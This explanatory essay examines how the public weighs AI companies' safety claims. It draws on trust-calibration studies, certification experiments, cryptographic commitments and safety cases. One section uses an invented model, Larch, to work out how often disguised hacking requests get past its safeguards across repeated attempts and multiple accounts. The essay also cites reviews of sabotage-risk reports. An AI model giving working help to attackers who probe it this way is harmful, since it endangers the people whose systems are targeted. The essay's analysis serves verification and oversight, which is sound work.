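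In another experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their own accuracy was 49.8% after they saw its answer. Reading its explanation as well made them more confident, but their accuracy was then 48.8%. They probably relied on the AI too little, and the explanations didn't fix that.

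Earlier studies found similar problems. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI appropriately, and have sometimes made their reliance less appropriate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than some other explanations did, but less likely to keep their own correct answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

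Results on an AI's stated confidence are mixed. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* felt more confident when the AI was more certain, whichever type of explanation they saw. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered more. Stated confidence is useful only if the AI is right more often when it is more certain.

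Feedback on accuracy works much better. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right. Participants first answered on their own, then later discussed five of the questions with the assistant and could change their answer after each conversation. Some had a helpful assistant that had argued for the correct answer in every earlier conversation, and others had an unhelpful one that had always argued for the wrong answer.

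When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that case. So even after several conversations, people who received no feedback were no more wary of an assistant that had always been wrong than of one that had always been right.

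Real assistants are rarely wrong every time, and many everyday questions are easier to check than the ones in these experiments. But the experiments show why a long history of use doesn't guarantee good calibration. Participants tended to rely heavily on the assistants at first, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of errors. The conversations, in which the assistant defended its answer, did not provide that evidence.

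### Why the public is in a harder position

Some researchers apply the idea of calibration to whole populations. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggest that the public's trust should ideally match automation's stage of development. But calibration experiments depend on conditions that the public rarely has. For instance, the experimenters knew the right answers, and participants could face the same kind of question repeatedly.

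People get almost no feedback on claims about rare or future harms. Suppose one company's practices carry a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's carry a 0.1% chance (both numbers are invented). The more dangerous company would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, so a ten-year record without one would raise the odds that a company is the safer of the two by a factor of only about 1.7. The clearest feedback would be the catastrophe itself, which would come too late to be useful.

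Other claims can be tested sooner. Outside researchers can try to trick a newly released model into giving forbidden help, and anyone can check whether a company published a report by the date it promised. People could judge a company's other claims by its record on these, but a good record on publication dates is weak evidence about what the company would admit after a worrying internal test. The company knows which of its claims outsiders can test, and it may be careful only with those.

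The public has to judge a company as well as a system. Lee and See include a system's purpose among the grounds for trusting it, but a company's intentions can change after people have decided to trust it. A pump controller doesn't become less reliable because its operators trust it, although they may watch it less closely. But a company that expects people to believe it may spend less on testing or feel less pressure to admit a problem. The company's chance of calling an unsafe system safe, which is one term in the likelihood ratio, depends partly on how closely its audience examines the evidence.

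It can therefore make sense to trust a company in one respect and not in another. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) gives the example of trusting someone's competence while distrusting their integrity. A person might believe that Anthropic's engineers can measure a model's hacking skills accurately and still doubt that the company would delay a profitable release because of the result.

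### The cost of doubting everything

When people can't judge claims one by one, they are likely to fall back on their general opinion of the speaker. If that opinion is low, they will discount true assurances along with false ones, which leads to disuse of information, much as when an operator ignores an alarm.

The McCombs School of Business's *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies, with nearly 12,000 participants in total, in which a single good or bad experience with one person affected participants' willingness to trust someone else who had done nothing to earn or lose that trust. In ten of the studies, people exchanged money with a partner in an online game and later decided whether to trust a different person. In the others, they read about everyday situations, such as asking a co-worker to keep a secret.

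Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people saw a second opinion that disagreed with an AI's advice. They then relied on the AI less whether or not it was right, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

However, these studies concern strangers, co-workers and machines. Nobody seems to have shown people a mix of true and false safety claims from AI companies and measured whether the more distrustful participants rejected both kinds equally. The idea that distrustful members of the public would do so is therefore a prediction, though one with reasonable support.

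To illustrate the costs with invented numbers, suppose AI companies issue 100 assurances, of which 80 are true and 20 are false.

- A distrustful public believes 30 of them without being able to tell which are true. On average, it accepts 24 true assurances and 6 false ones.
- A campaign to build trust doubles the number of assurances that people believe. They now accept 48 true assurances and 12 false ones.
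- Better evidence helps people choose which 30 assurances to believe. They accept 28 true assurances and 2 false ones.

The campaign would double trust, which would look like a success in opinion polls, but people would also believe twice as many falsehoods, and one of those might concern a dangerous model. The better evidence would protect people more from false assurances, even though it would leave average trust unchanged.

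The same reasoning applies to companies' incentives. If people believe a company's assurances equally often with or without good evidence, the company gains no credibility by being honest. This is true whether the public is very trusting or very distrustful. A company gains credibility by being honest only when people respond to evidence that an honest company can produce more easily than a dishonest one.

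Research on calibration supports giving people information that helps them tell good claims from bad, rather than trying to raise the average level of trust. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar argument to the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that the aim should be to make institutions trustworthy rather than to encourage people to trust more.

The experiments on explanations suggest that some information would not help people judge safety claims. If a system card of more than 200 pages affects readers as longer explanations affected Steyvers's participants, it could make them more confident without improving their judgment. Someone who reads a table of test results still doesn't know whether the company ran the right tests or what it left out. A label or certificate wouldn't help either if unsafe systems could get one as easily as safe ones.

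It might be more useful for a company to be frank about where its tests fall short. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. A company that says which dangers it can't yet test for might therefore lose less trust than one whose limitations come out after an incident. Findings about industrial controllers may not apply to companies, but the disclosure would also help readers decide which assurances to discount.

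### When distrust does some good

Many political theorists see some distrust as valuable. Maggetti cites Russell Hardin, Piotr Sztompka and Mark Warren for the view that a degree of skepticism can prevent misbehavior and keep institutions in check if it works through proper oversight. He recommends "watchful trust", in which people rely on an institution but continue to monitor it. He also describes proposals for "institutionalized distrust" of AI, which would build skepticism and verification into the rules, much as a constitution divides power so that nobody has to rely on a ruler's good character.

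On this view, the 86% of Americans who would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards aren't making a mistake even if every company is honest, because their demand may be part of what keeps the companies honest. Maggetti still counts distrust of a trustworthy system as unwarranted, because it wastes opportunities, but he considers unwarranted trust more dangerous.

A listener can also have good reason to refuse an assurance that is probably true. Suppose accepting an unsafe system would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. Accepting the system then makes sense only if it is more than 90% likely to be safe. In an earlier example, a fairly credible assurance brought a listener's confidence to 88%. That listener should still reject the system, and doing so wouldn't show that they had misjudged the company.

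But general suspicion is different from vigilance. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people monitored an automated system whose reliability stayed constant. People with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those with a weak tendency caught 18.7%. They also cite research in which trusting people were no more gullible than others and were better at predicting other people's trustworthiness. They suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, but say this needs more study.

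In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the participants who best resisted the AI's persuasion scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard. This hints that vigilance requires thinking claims through. A voter who dismisses every system card without reading it does nothing to catch a false claim. Distrust is useful when it leads someone to check a claim, or to support people who can, and then to change their mind if the claim holds up.

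### There is no agreed measure of what companies deserve

Saying that people trust AI companies too little assumes that somebody knows the right amount. Piehl and colleagues found the same assumption in research on AI in healthcare, where 11 of the 82 publications they reviewed discussed "overtrust" or "undertrust". These terms imply a standard for how much trust a system should get, but the literature leaves open who sets it. Piehl and colleagues also doubt that trustworthiness is a stable property, separate from the people and institutions that judge it.

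That objection seems overstated for a tool with a known error rate. Mishra and colleagues could show that people wrongly rejected advice because they knew which advice was correct. The objection is much more convincing for AI companies, because nobody has an equivalent set of correct answers for them. Even the 2025 scores for the White House commitments measured only what companies had disclosed.

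A better measure would start by listing each company's past safety claims and recording which turned out to be true. It would include claims about models the company never released and allow for dangers no one has discovered yet. Even then, it would cover few claims about catastrophe, since most of those have not had a real test. Researchers would also need to convert survey answers into the share of claims people think are false. When someone says they have "not so much" trust in AI leaders, it's unclear whether they think one assurance in ten is false or nine in ten.

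Nobody can yet show that the public trusts AI companies too little or too much. It is easier to show that people fail to distinguish between companies, because that only requires comparing one company with another. Many Americans have no view on a given AI brand, so they can hardly be responding to differences in the companies' records. Republicans' and Democrats' doubts about the companies also shifted in opposite directions, which suggests that many people were responding to something other than safety records.

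## Do people believe a safety claim more when outsiders have checked it?

If people don't believe an AI company's account of its own systems, an obvious remedy is to have someone else check it. 86% of Americans want companies to meet independent safety standards. Supporters of outside checking argue that people should find an outsider's verdict more credible because the outsider has less to gain from calling a system safe. Skeptics reply that people can come to distrust the checkers too, particularly if the company pays them, and that publishing more results gives people more to doubt.

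Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that safety claims would be more credible if independent certifiers checked how AI systems perform in real use. They compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims equally. A developer that spends heavily on safety then gets little credit for it. They argue that publishing more about its systems won't solve this, because nobody has verified what it publishes, and that publishing more also gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue a list of its weaknesses. The paper is advocacy, though, and doesn't test whether certificates change what anyone believes.

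Both sides could be right, about different checkers. Take again the listener whose confidence that a system is safe rises only from 70% to 71% after the company's assurance. Now add a checker that, in the listener's view, passes 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. A pass from this checker takes the listener to 88%. If the listener thinks the checker passes 85% of unsafe systems, a pass takes them only to 72%. (Both figures assume that the checker doesn't repeat the company's mistakes, for example by relying on its test data.)

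A useful check must also be able to lower belief. If 70% of systems are safe, the stricter checker passes 72% of all systems. Someone who knows only the checker's verdicts should be 87.5% confident in the systems that pass and 25% confident in those that fail, so their average confidence across all systems is still 70%. Good checking should therefore move trust from the systems that fail to the ones that pass, and it won't raise trust overall unless people were too distrustful to begin with.

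### O'Neill's case against openness for its own sake

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a similar point in the BBC's Reith Lectures. In the excerpts published as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), she argues that to place trust well, people need information about a claim and about whoever is making it, and a way to judge that information.

Openness often gives people information without the means to judge it. A large amount of unsorted material can leave people more confused, and O'Neill sees little reason to expect it to increase trust unless people already trust whoever sorts and assesses it. Openness can even make the information worse, because people who know that everything they write will become public may write something bland or evasive. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that it helps if people can trace a particular statement to its source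 and run some checks on that source.

In a later talk, *What makes a Good Auditor*, O'Neill describes the aim as placing and refusing trust intelligently. Audits can serve this aim by giving institutions a reason to behave well and by giving non-experts indirect evidence about who deserves trust. If an audit's report is too technical for non-experts to use, it can still improve behavior but won't help them decide whom to trust. A simpler report may rely on doubtful assumptions. O'Neill's example is school league tables, which are easy to read only because they make assumptions such as that a top grade means the same in every subject. Among AI safety documents, a 200-page system card is too technical, and a one-word safety label relies on doubtful assumptions.

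O'Neill's historical evidence is weaker than her argument. She points out that public trust in Britain seemed to fall during the decades when audits and targets multiplied, but falling trust may have caused the demand for audits, or something else may have driven both. Some experimental evidence also suggests that disclosure can help. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how much information buyers received in a simulated market of good and bad AI systems. Even partial disclosure could improve people's decisions. Those buyers could use what they learned to choose between products, which is the condition O'Neill sets.

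O'Neill accepts that checking never removes the need for trust, since somebody has to check the checkers. That is less of a problem if each check is easier to judge than the one before. Few people can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but many could find out who pays an auditor and whether that auditor has ever given a client a failing result.

### Labels, certificates and a mathematical proof

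A favorable label is the weakest kind of signal. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". The participants then judged three scenarios about AI that assists drivers and answered eight questions about the technology.

People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that the technology cares about our well-being (p = 0.003). Their odds of giving a higher rating were an estimated 1.6 times those of the other group, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.2. They were no more likely to think it competent (p = 0.795) or to say they would use it (p = 0.596). They also expected it to be easier to learn, but that difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and with eight questions, one such result could easily be due to chance.

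The finding about well-being may be partly an artifact. The "trustworthy" group read that such AI "should care about ethical norms", and soon afterward answered a question about whether the technology cares. The experiment also had no group that saw no label, so it can't show whether either word is better than nothing. Still, it hints that a warm word in a safety claim can improve people's view of a system's benevolence without giving them any information about its ability.

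Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger signals in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser at an online bank invest some of it. One group got an AI called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group was told that FinBot had been certified by TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety tests. A third was told that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked correctly. A fourth got a certified human adviser.

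| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof made people trust FinBot more. The type of assurance accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust, and trust was slightly lower with either assurance than with none. Given the size of the groups, either assurance is unlikely to have raised trust by much more than a tenth of a point. The investment results are less conclusive. People whose FinBot came with the proof invested more on average, but the amounts varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

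People did feel that they understood the proven FinBot better than the one with no assurance. This is odd, because they never saw the proof and so could learn very little from it about how FinBot works. O'Neill says that people who have proofs don't need trust, but these participants had only a bank's word that a proof existed, so they still had to trust the bank.

The certificate's wording may also have mattered. Tausch and colleagues told participants that it did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, only that FinBot met certain standards and followed appropriate processes. Participants who trusted FinBot no more after reading this may have interpreted the certificate sensibly. Finally, participants learned that their adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. This changed their trust far more than any assurance had, but the public rarely gets such feedback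 on claims about catastrophic risk.

An earlier experiment, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This is what we would expect from the likelihood ratio, since a pass means little to someone who thinks the checker would pass anything. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, similarly found that people's acceptance of the labels depended largely on whether they trusted the platform applying them.

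More encouragingly, three other experiments found that a simple certification label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, and lowered trust in systems without a label. According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, *Certified But Imperfect*, a study of 644 people, found that certificates raised trust at first, but the effect faded as people used the system. When a certified system then proved unreliable, it disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, so a certificate can later reduce trust in the company.

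None of these experiments seems to compare a company's own assurance, a third party's certificate and a government's approval for the same AI system. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest come closest to testing government approval in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. They ran two survey experiments on whether officials can convince citizens that a public AI project is trustworthy, and they stress the limits of such messages. But in these experiments the government was vouching for its own project, not approving someone else's.

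The other gap concerns "ethics-washing", which means advertising high ethical standards without keeping to them. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025), the nearest experiment, studied how 401 people reacted to companies that lied about using AI. People judged a company harshly if it falsely denied using AI, apparently because they felt betrayed, but they didn't penalize a company that falsely boasted of using it. If they were equally tolerant of false boasts about safety, companies would have little reason to avoid them. But people may well react more harshly to a lie about safety, because it could get someone hurt.

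### What certification has done elsewhere

Seals on shopping websites have a longer history and offer a loose analogy. According to Lins and Sunyaev (2017), findings on whether certificates for digital services work are inconsistent. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which labels had no effect on trust and a 2016 study in which trust rose and people worried less.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites' trust seals with independent data on the sites' safety. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without its certificate. TRUSTe did little checking, and a dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a reputable one. An AI safety seal with the same problems would make people's beliefs about safety less accurate whenever it persuaded them.

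Restaurant inspections are a more encouraging comparison. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a public inspector's hygiene grade in the window. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but later researchers disputed this. The grades had advantages that an AI certificate would probably lack. Inspectors knew what a dirty kitchen looks like, the county didn't depend on any one restaurant for its income, and diners could compare an A with a C on the same street. People in the FinBot experiments couldn't make such a comparison, because none of them saw an adviser that had failed its check.

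### When a company admits its own failures

A company might also gain credibility by saying things that hurt its own interests, even without an outside checker. In a classic experiment published in 1966 by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, participants read the arguments of either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker law enforcement, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* attributes the result to people's greater trust in speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

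Later experiments found the same pattern with new speakers and topics. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that a politician's speech for protecting the environment was more persuasive if the politician's background or audience had led people to expect the opposite. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that a false rumor about American health care reform lost more support when the person rejecting it was a Republican, whose party opposed the reform.

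For companies, the closest research is on "stealing thunder", or revealing bad news about yourself before someone else does. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 2005 that people found an organization more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when others disclosed it. But in a 2003 study of mock jurors, stealing thunder worked less well once the opposing lawyer told them it was a tactic. Andrew Ng's charge that AI companies issue warnings to make their technology look powerful could have a similar effect on the public.

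How far this applies to AI companies depends on what they admit. OpenAI's warning about Astra's hacking skills also advertised the model. Anthropic's admission that a misconfiguration had connected its hacking tests to the internet is a clearer case, because a mistake like that doesn't attract customers. People who hear that admission have good reason to believe it.

It is less clear how much the admission should help the company's next assurance. Suppose a listener thinks that testing reveals a danger half the time and that the company then admits it only a fifth of the time. The chance that the company would call an unsafe system safe, *b*, is then 0.9, and an assurance raises the listener's confidence that the system is safe from 70% to 71%. If a candid report convinces them that the company admits problems three fifths of the time, *b* falls to 0.7 and the next assurance raises their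 confidence to 76%. But a report of a botched test is also evidence about competence. If it also convinces the listener that testing catches only three dangers in ten, the assurance raises their confidence only to 73%. Candor would still help a little in this example, but a bad enough failure would cancel the gain.

If the law required companies to report incidents, a report would be weaker evidence of candor, but it may be more reliable if the company faces a penalty for leaving things out. No experiment appears to have tested any of this with AI developers, for instance by showing some people only a company's safety assurance and others an account of its model's failures followed by the same assurance.

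### Whom people want to do the checking

Americans agree much more on wanting a check than on who should carry it out. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an online survey of 1,000 adults on August 18, 2026. The most popular choice to monitor AI safety was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, but only 23% chose it. Another 18% preferred a coalition of AI technology leaders, 13% an international board of industry experts and 11% an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress, while 20% weren't sure. (Just Capital attributes the 23% to people who use AI daily. That can't be right if it was their top choice, because 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, so the figure presumably covers all adults.)

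So 42% chose one of three bodies made up of industry leaders or experts, although roughly three quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. The two surveys used different samples, but the results needn't conflict, because some people may distrust those leaders and still think that only insiders understand the technology well enough to check it. Daily users were more likely than others to support industry-led oversight. They were also more likely to support pausing or slowing development so that each release can be evaluated more carefully (78%, against 72% of all adults).

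Answers also depend on the options people are given. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half chose an option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and non-profits, and about 26% chose technology companies. Because the question was about managing risk in general and grouped several bodies together, it doesn't show that Americans would prefer a United Nations inspector to a federal one. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews with people whose work involves thinking about labels. Their most popular option was a label from an unbiased third-party authority.

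People who want oversight won't necessarily believe what the overseer reports. In Just Capital's survey, 55% of adults said that slowing development would increase their trust in AI models, but they were predicting their own reactions, and such predictions may be inaccurate. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI, but they also understood those seals least. People's trust didn't change when Tausch and colleagues offered them something similar.

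People can reasonably want an inspection and then ignore the result. A diner who never looks at hygiene grades may still be glad that the cook expects an inspector. This effect on the people being inspected is the first of the two uses that O'Neill gives for audits, and it doesn't depend on the public reading a report. But it can't make a company's assurances more credible to people who don't know that the inspection happened, or who think the inspector would have passed anything.

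### Passing a check and deserving trust

Even a sound certificate can mislead people about what the checker looked at. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that covered a website's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although the check had not covered the products.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, warn of a similar confusion in law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act aimed to make AI trustworthy, but treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. A conformity assessment before sale would determine whether a high-risk system's risks were acceptable, and many developers could choose to carry it out themselves.

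Laux and colleagues object that whether a risk is acceptable is partly a value judgment, and citizens may not share the experts' values. A regulator might reasonably accept a small chance of harm from a system that benefits millions of people, but people who would bear the harm without benefiting could reasonably object. They also argue that trustworthiness depends on how a system and the institution using it behave over time, so they call it futile to label a complex AI system "trustworthy" before it reaches the market.

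They were writing about the proposal, not the final law, and mainly about AI in public services, where people often can't opt out. The warning applies to frontier models too, because people can't opt out of the effects of a catastrophe either. It also gives a distrustful public a fair reason to discount some certificates. A person could fully believe an auditor's report that a model met its safety threshold and still think that the company set the threshold too low or will lower it next year.

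## How a company can turn a promise into a claim others can check

Even a fully independent auditor couldn't check the promise "we tested this model thoroughly and it is safe to release" until the company said more exactly what it meant. The company may have dozens of versions of the model, and no finding could prove that its tests weren't thorough.

Suppose the promise is about a model called Larch, and the main worry is that Larch will help people break into computer systems. (The model and its numbers are invented.) The company could replace the vague parts of the promise with specific ones.

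| What a checker needs to know | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Which model? | Larch 2.1, with the safeguards that customers will get |
| Safe from what harm? | Giving working help to someone trying to break into a computer system |
| Tested how? | 1,000 disguised requests for such help, written by outside security professionals |
| How safe is safe enough? | Larch must give working help with fewer than 1% of the requests, a limit the company published on March 2 |
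| What was the result? | Working help with 4 requests, or 0.4% |
| When did the test take place? | March 9 to 20 |
| When does the claim lapse? | When the company retrains Larch, changes its safeguards or gives it new tools, and on September 20 at the latest |

The number of requests matters as much as the result. If Larch's true failure rate on requests like these were above about 0.9%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing four or fewer failures. Zero failures in 100 requests would be weaker evidence, even though it sounds better, because a true failure rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

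The company promises much less in the new claim than in the old one. It promises nothing about biological weapons and doesn't call Larch safe. But readers can now see those gaps and ask about them. They still have to trust the company on several points. For instance, it might have tried the test privately before announcing the 1% limit, or tested a more cautious version than the one it released.

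### What developers have built since 2020

In their 2020 report on verifiable claims, Brundage and colleagues described three kinds of mechanisms that could support such claims. Institutional mechanisms, such as audits and rewards for finding flaws, change people's incentives or let outsiders see what a developer does. Software mechanisms produce evidence about a particular system, such as a log of how its developer built it. Hardware mechanisms use the computers themselves to show what is running on them or how much computing power a project used. They also warned that some important claims can't be verified.

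The institutional mechanisms have made the most progress. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) reported that red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, still worked mostly inside large companies and government laboratories. Since then, system cards have begun to cite outside testers frequently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of frontier AI. California also now requires developers to report serious incidents to the state.

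Hardware mechanisms are further behind. Chips with protected areas for AI work are on sale, but a pilot that used them to evaluate models involved only small systems that no customer relied on. The 2020 report also recommended that laboratories measure the computing power behind a project in great detail, which would help outsiders confirm that a company had no secret training runs. This is still so difficult that, according to the 2026 paper, auditors will probably rely on the company's word in less intensive audits.

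### Fixing the threshold before the test

A company that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. If Larch had failed 1.4% of the time before the company published a limit, the company could have set the limit at 2%. It could also have run several tests and published only the best result.

Suppose a safe model passes a given test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time by luck. If the company announces one test in advance and its model passes, a listener who was 70% confident that the model is safe should become 88% confident. If the company runs five unrelated tests of this kind without announcing them and reports only one that the model passed, an unsafe model will pass at least one test 83% of the time. The reported pass should then raise the listener's confidence only to 74%.

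Medicine offers a precedent. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart and lung trials published before 2000 had found a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 trials published after 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, found one. Other things about the trials may have changed, but such a large drop suggests that many earlier researchers chose their measure after seeing the data.

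The company first publishes the test and the threshold, then runs the test and reports the result, whatever it is. Anyone can confirm from the dates that the threshold came first. But outsiders still have to trust that the company didn't try the test privately beforehand, and that 1% is a sensible limit. Publishing the rule also doesn't force the company to keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though its policy was published, but publication did let everyone see the change.

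### Fixing a result without revealing it

The company behind Larch can't publish everything in advance. If the 1,000 requests were public, its engineers could train the model to refuse exactly those, and criminals could study them for ideas. A cryptographic commitment lets someone fix a document now and reveal it later, or reveal it only to an auditor. For the test requests, it works like this:

1. The testers put the requests in a file and add a long random number.
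2. They run the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64.
3. They publish the string, which reveals nothing useful about the requests.
4. After the test, they show the file to the auditor, who runs the same function and checks that the string matches.

Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The random number protects short secrets. Without it, if the company committed only to the number of failures, anyone could compute the string for every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

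A company can commit to a model version in the same way, by hashing its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. It can also commit to each of the 1,000 test transcripts separately, which makes spot checks much more powerful. Suppose Larch really failed 24 times, and the company mislabeled 20 of those failures as refusals. An auditor who reads 150 random transcripts has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. Because of the commitments, the company can't rewrite the transcripts after it learns which ones the auditor wants.

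A commitment proves that a document existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that the document is true. A company could also commit to three different thresholds and later reveal only the most convenient one. One remedy for this selective disclosure is to list every commitment publicly and treat any whose contents the company refuses to reveal as a failed test.

### Showing which model is running

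Commitments can show which version of Larch the auditor tested, but customers also need to know that the same version is answering their questions in June. Some chips can attest to what they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key. When the chip loads a model into its protected area, called a secure enclave, it hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with the secret key. An auditor can then use the public key to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and check that the hash matches the tested version's.

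Enclaves can also stop the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the auditor's questions during an evaluation. The pilot with small systems tested these protections. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took part, using Nvidia's H100 chips and software from the non-profit OpenMined.

An auditor who relies on attestation must still trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who has had physical access to the chip. The company could also attest honestly to one server and send most customers to others that run a different model. If Larch's safeguards run on a separate machine, the company could weaken them without changing the hash.

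A cheaper method needs no special hardware. The auditor puts the same questions to the tested model and the public one, then checks statistically whether the answers come from the same model. This gives a probability instead of a signature, and it might miss a small change to the model.

### Safety cases and how reviewers attack them

All of this could work perfectly and still not show that a 0.4% failure rate makes Larch safe to release. Showing that requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases.

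Larch's safety case might begin with the claim that releasing the model won't noticeably increase the number of successful break-ins. The argument is that attackers benefit only if Larch gives them working help, that its safeguards refuse almost all requests for such help, and that the company suspends accounts that keep trying. The evidence is the 1,000-request test and records of how quickly the company suspends accounts.

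A reviewer might start with the evidence and ask whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers. She might also look for a danger the safety case leaves out, such as thieves copying the weights and running Larch without any safeguards. Or she could accept all the evidence and challenge the argument. For example, if each disguised request has a 0.4% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 500 has an 87% chance of getting help at least once.

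The company could answer with records showing that it suspends accounts after about 20 attempts, which cuts the attacker's chance of success to 8%. The reviewer would then ask how many accounts one person can open. With 25 accounts, the attacker is back to 500 attempts. An outsider learns more about the danger from this exchange than from the 0.4% figure, and the company might fix the problem by making it harder to open accounts.

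In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. In May, METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and an explanation of how the two differed. Readers could therefore see part of what the company changed under criticism.

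It helps to judge a company's evidence and reasoning separately, because a company can be honest about its data and still reason badly from it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers worked from an unredacted copy of the report. They thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, and they assessed the rigor of its analysis separately.

An obvious weakness of safety cases is that the company writes them to persuade. A reviewer can test every step of the argument and still miss a danger that neither the reviewer nor the company thought of.

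### Making false statements expensive

Nobody outside the company can easily check whether it tried the test privately before announcing the threshold. The law can help here by punishing companies that lie. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

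A million-dollar fine wouldn't deter a company from making a false statement that let it release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, even if the company were certain to be caught. A publicly traded company risks much more, because investors can sue over false statements that affected its share price. Lying is also riskier when employees know the truth, particularly if the law protects those who report it.

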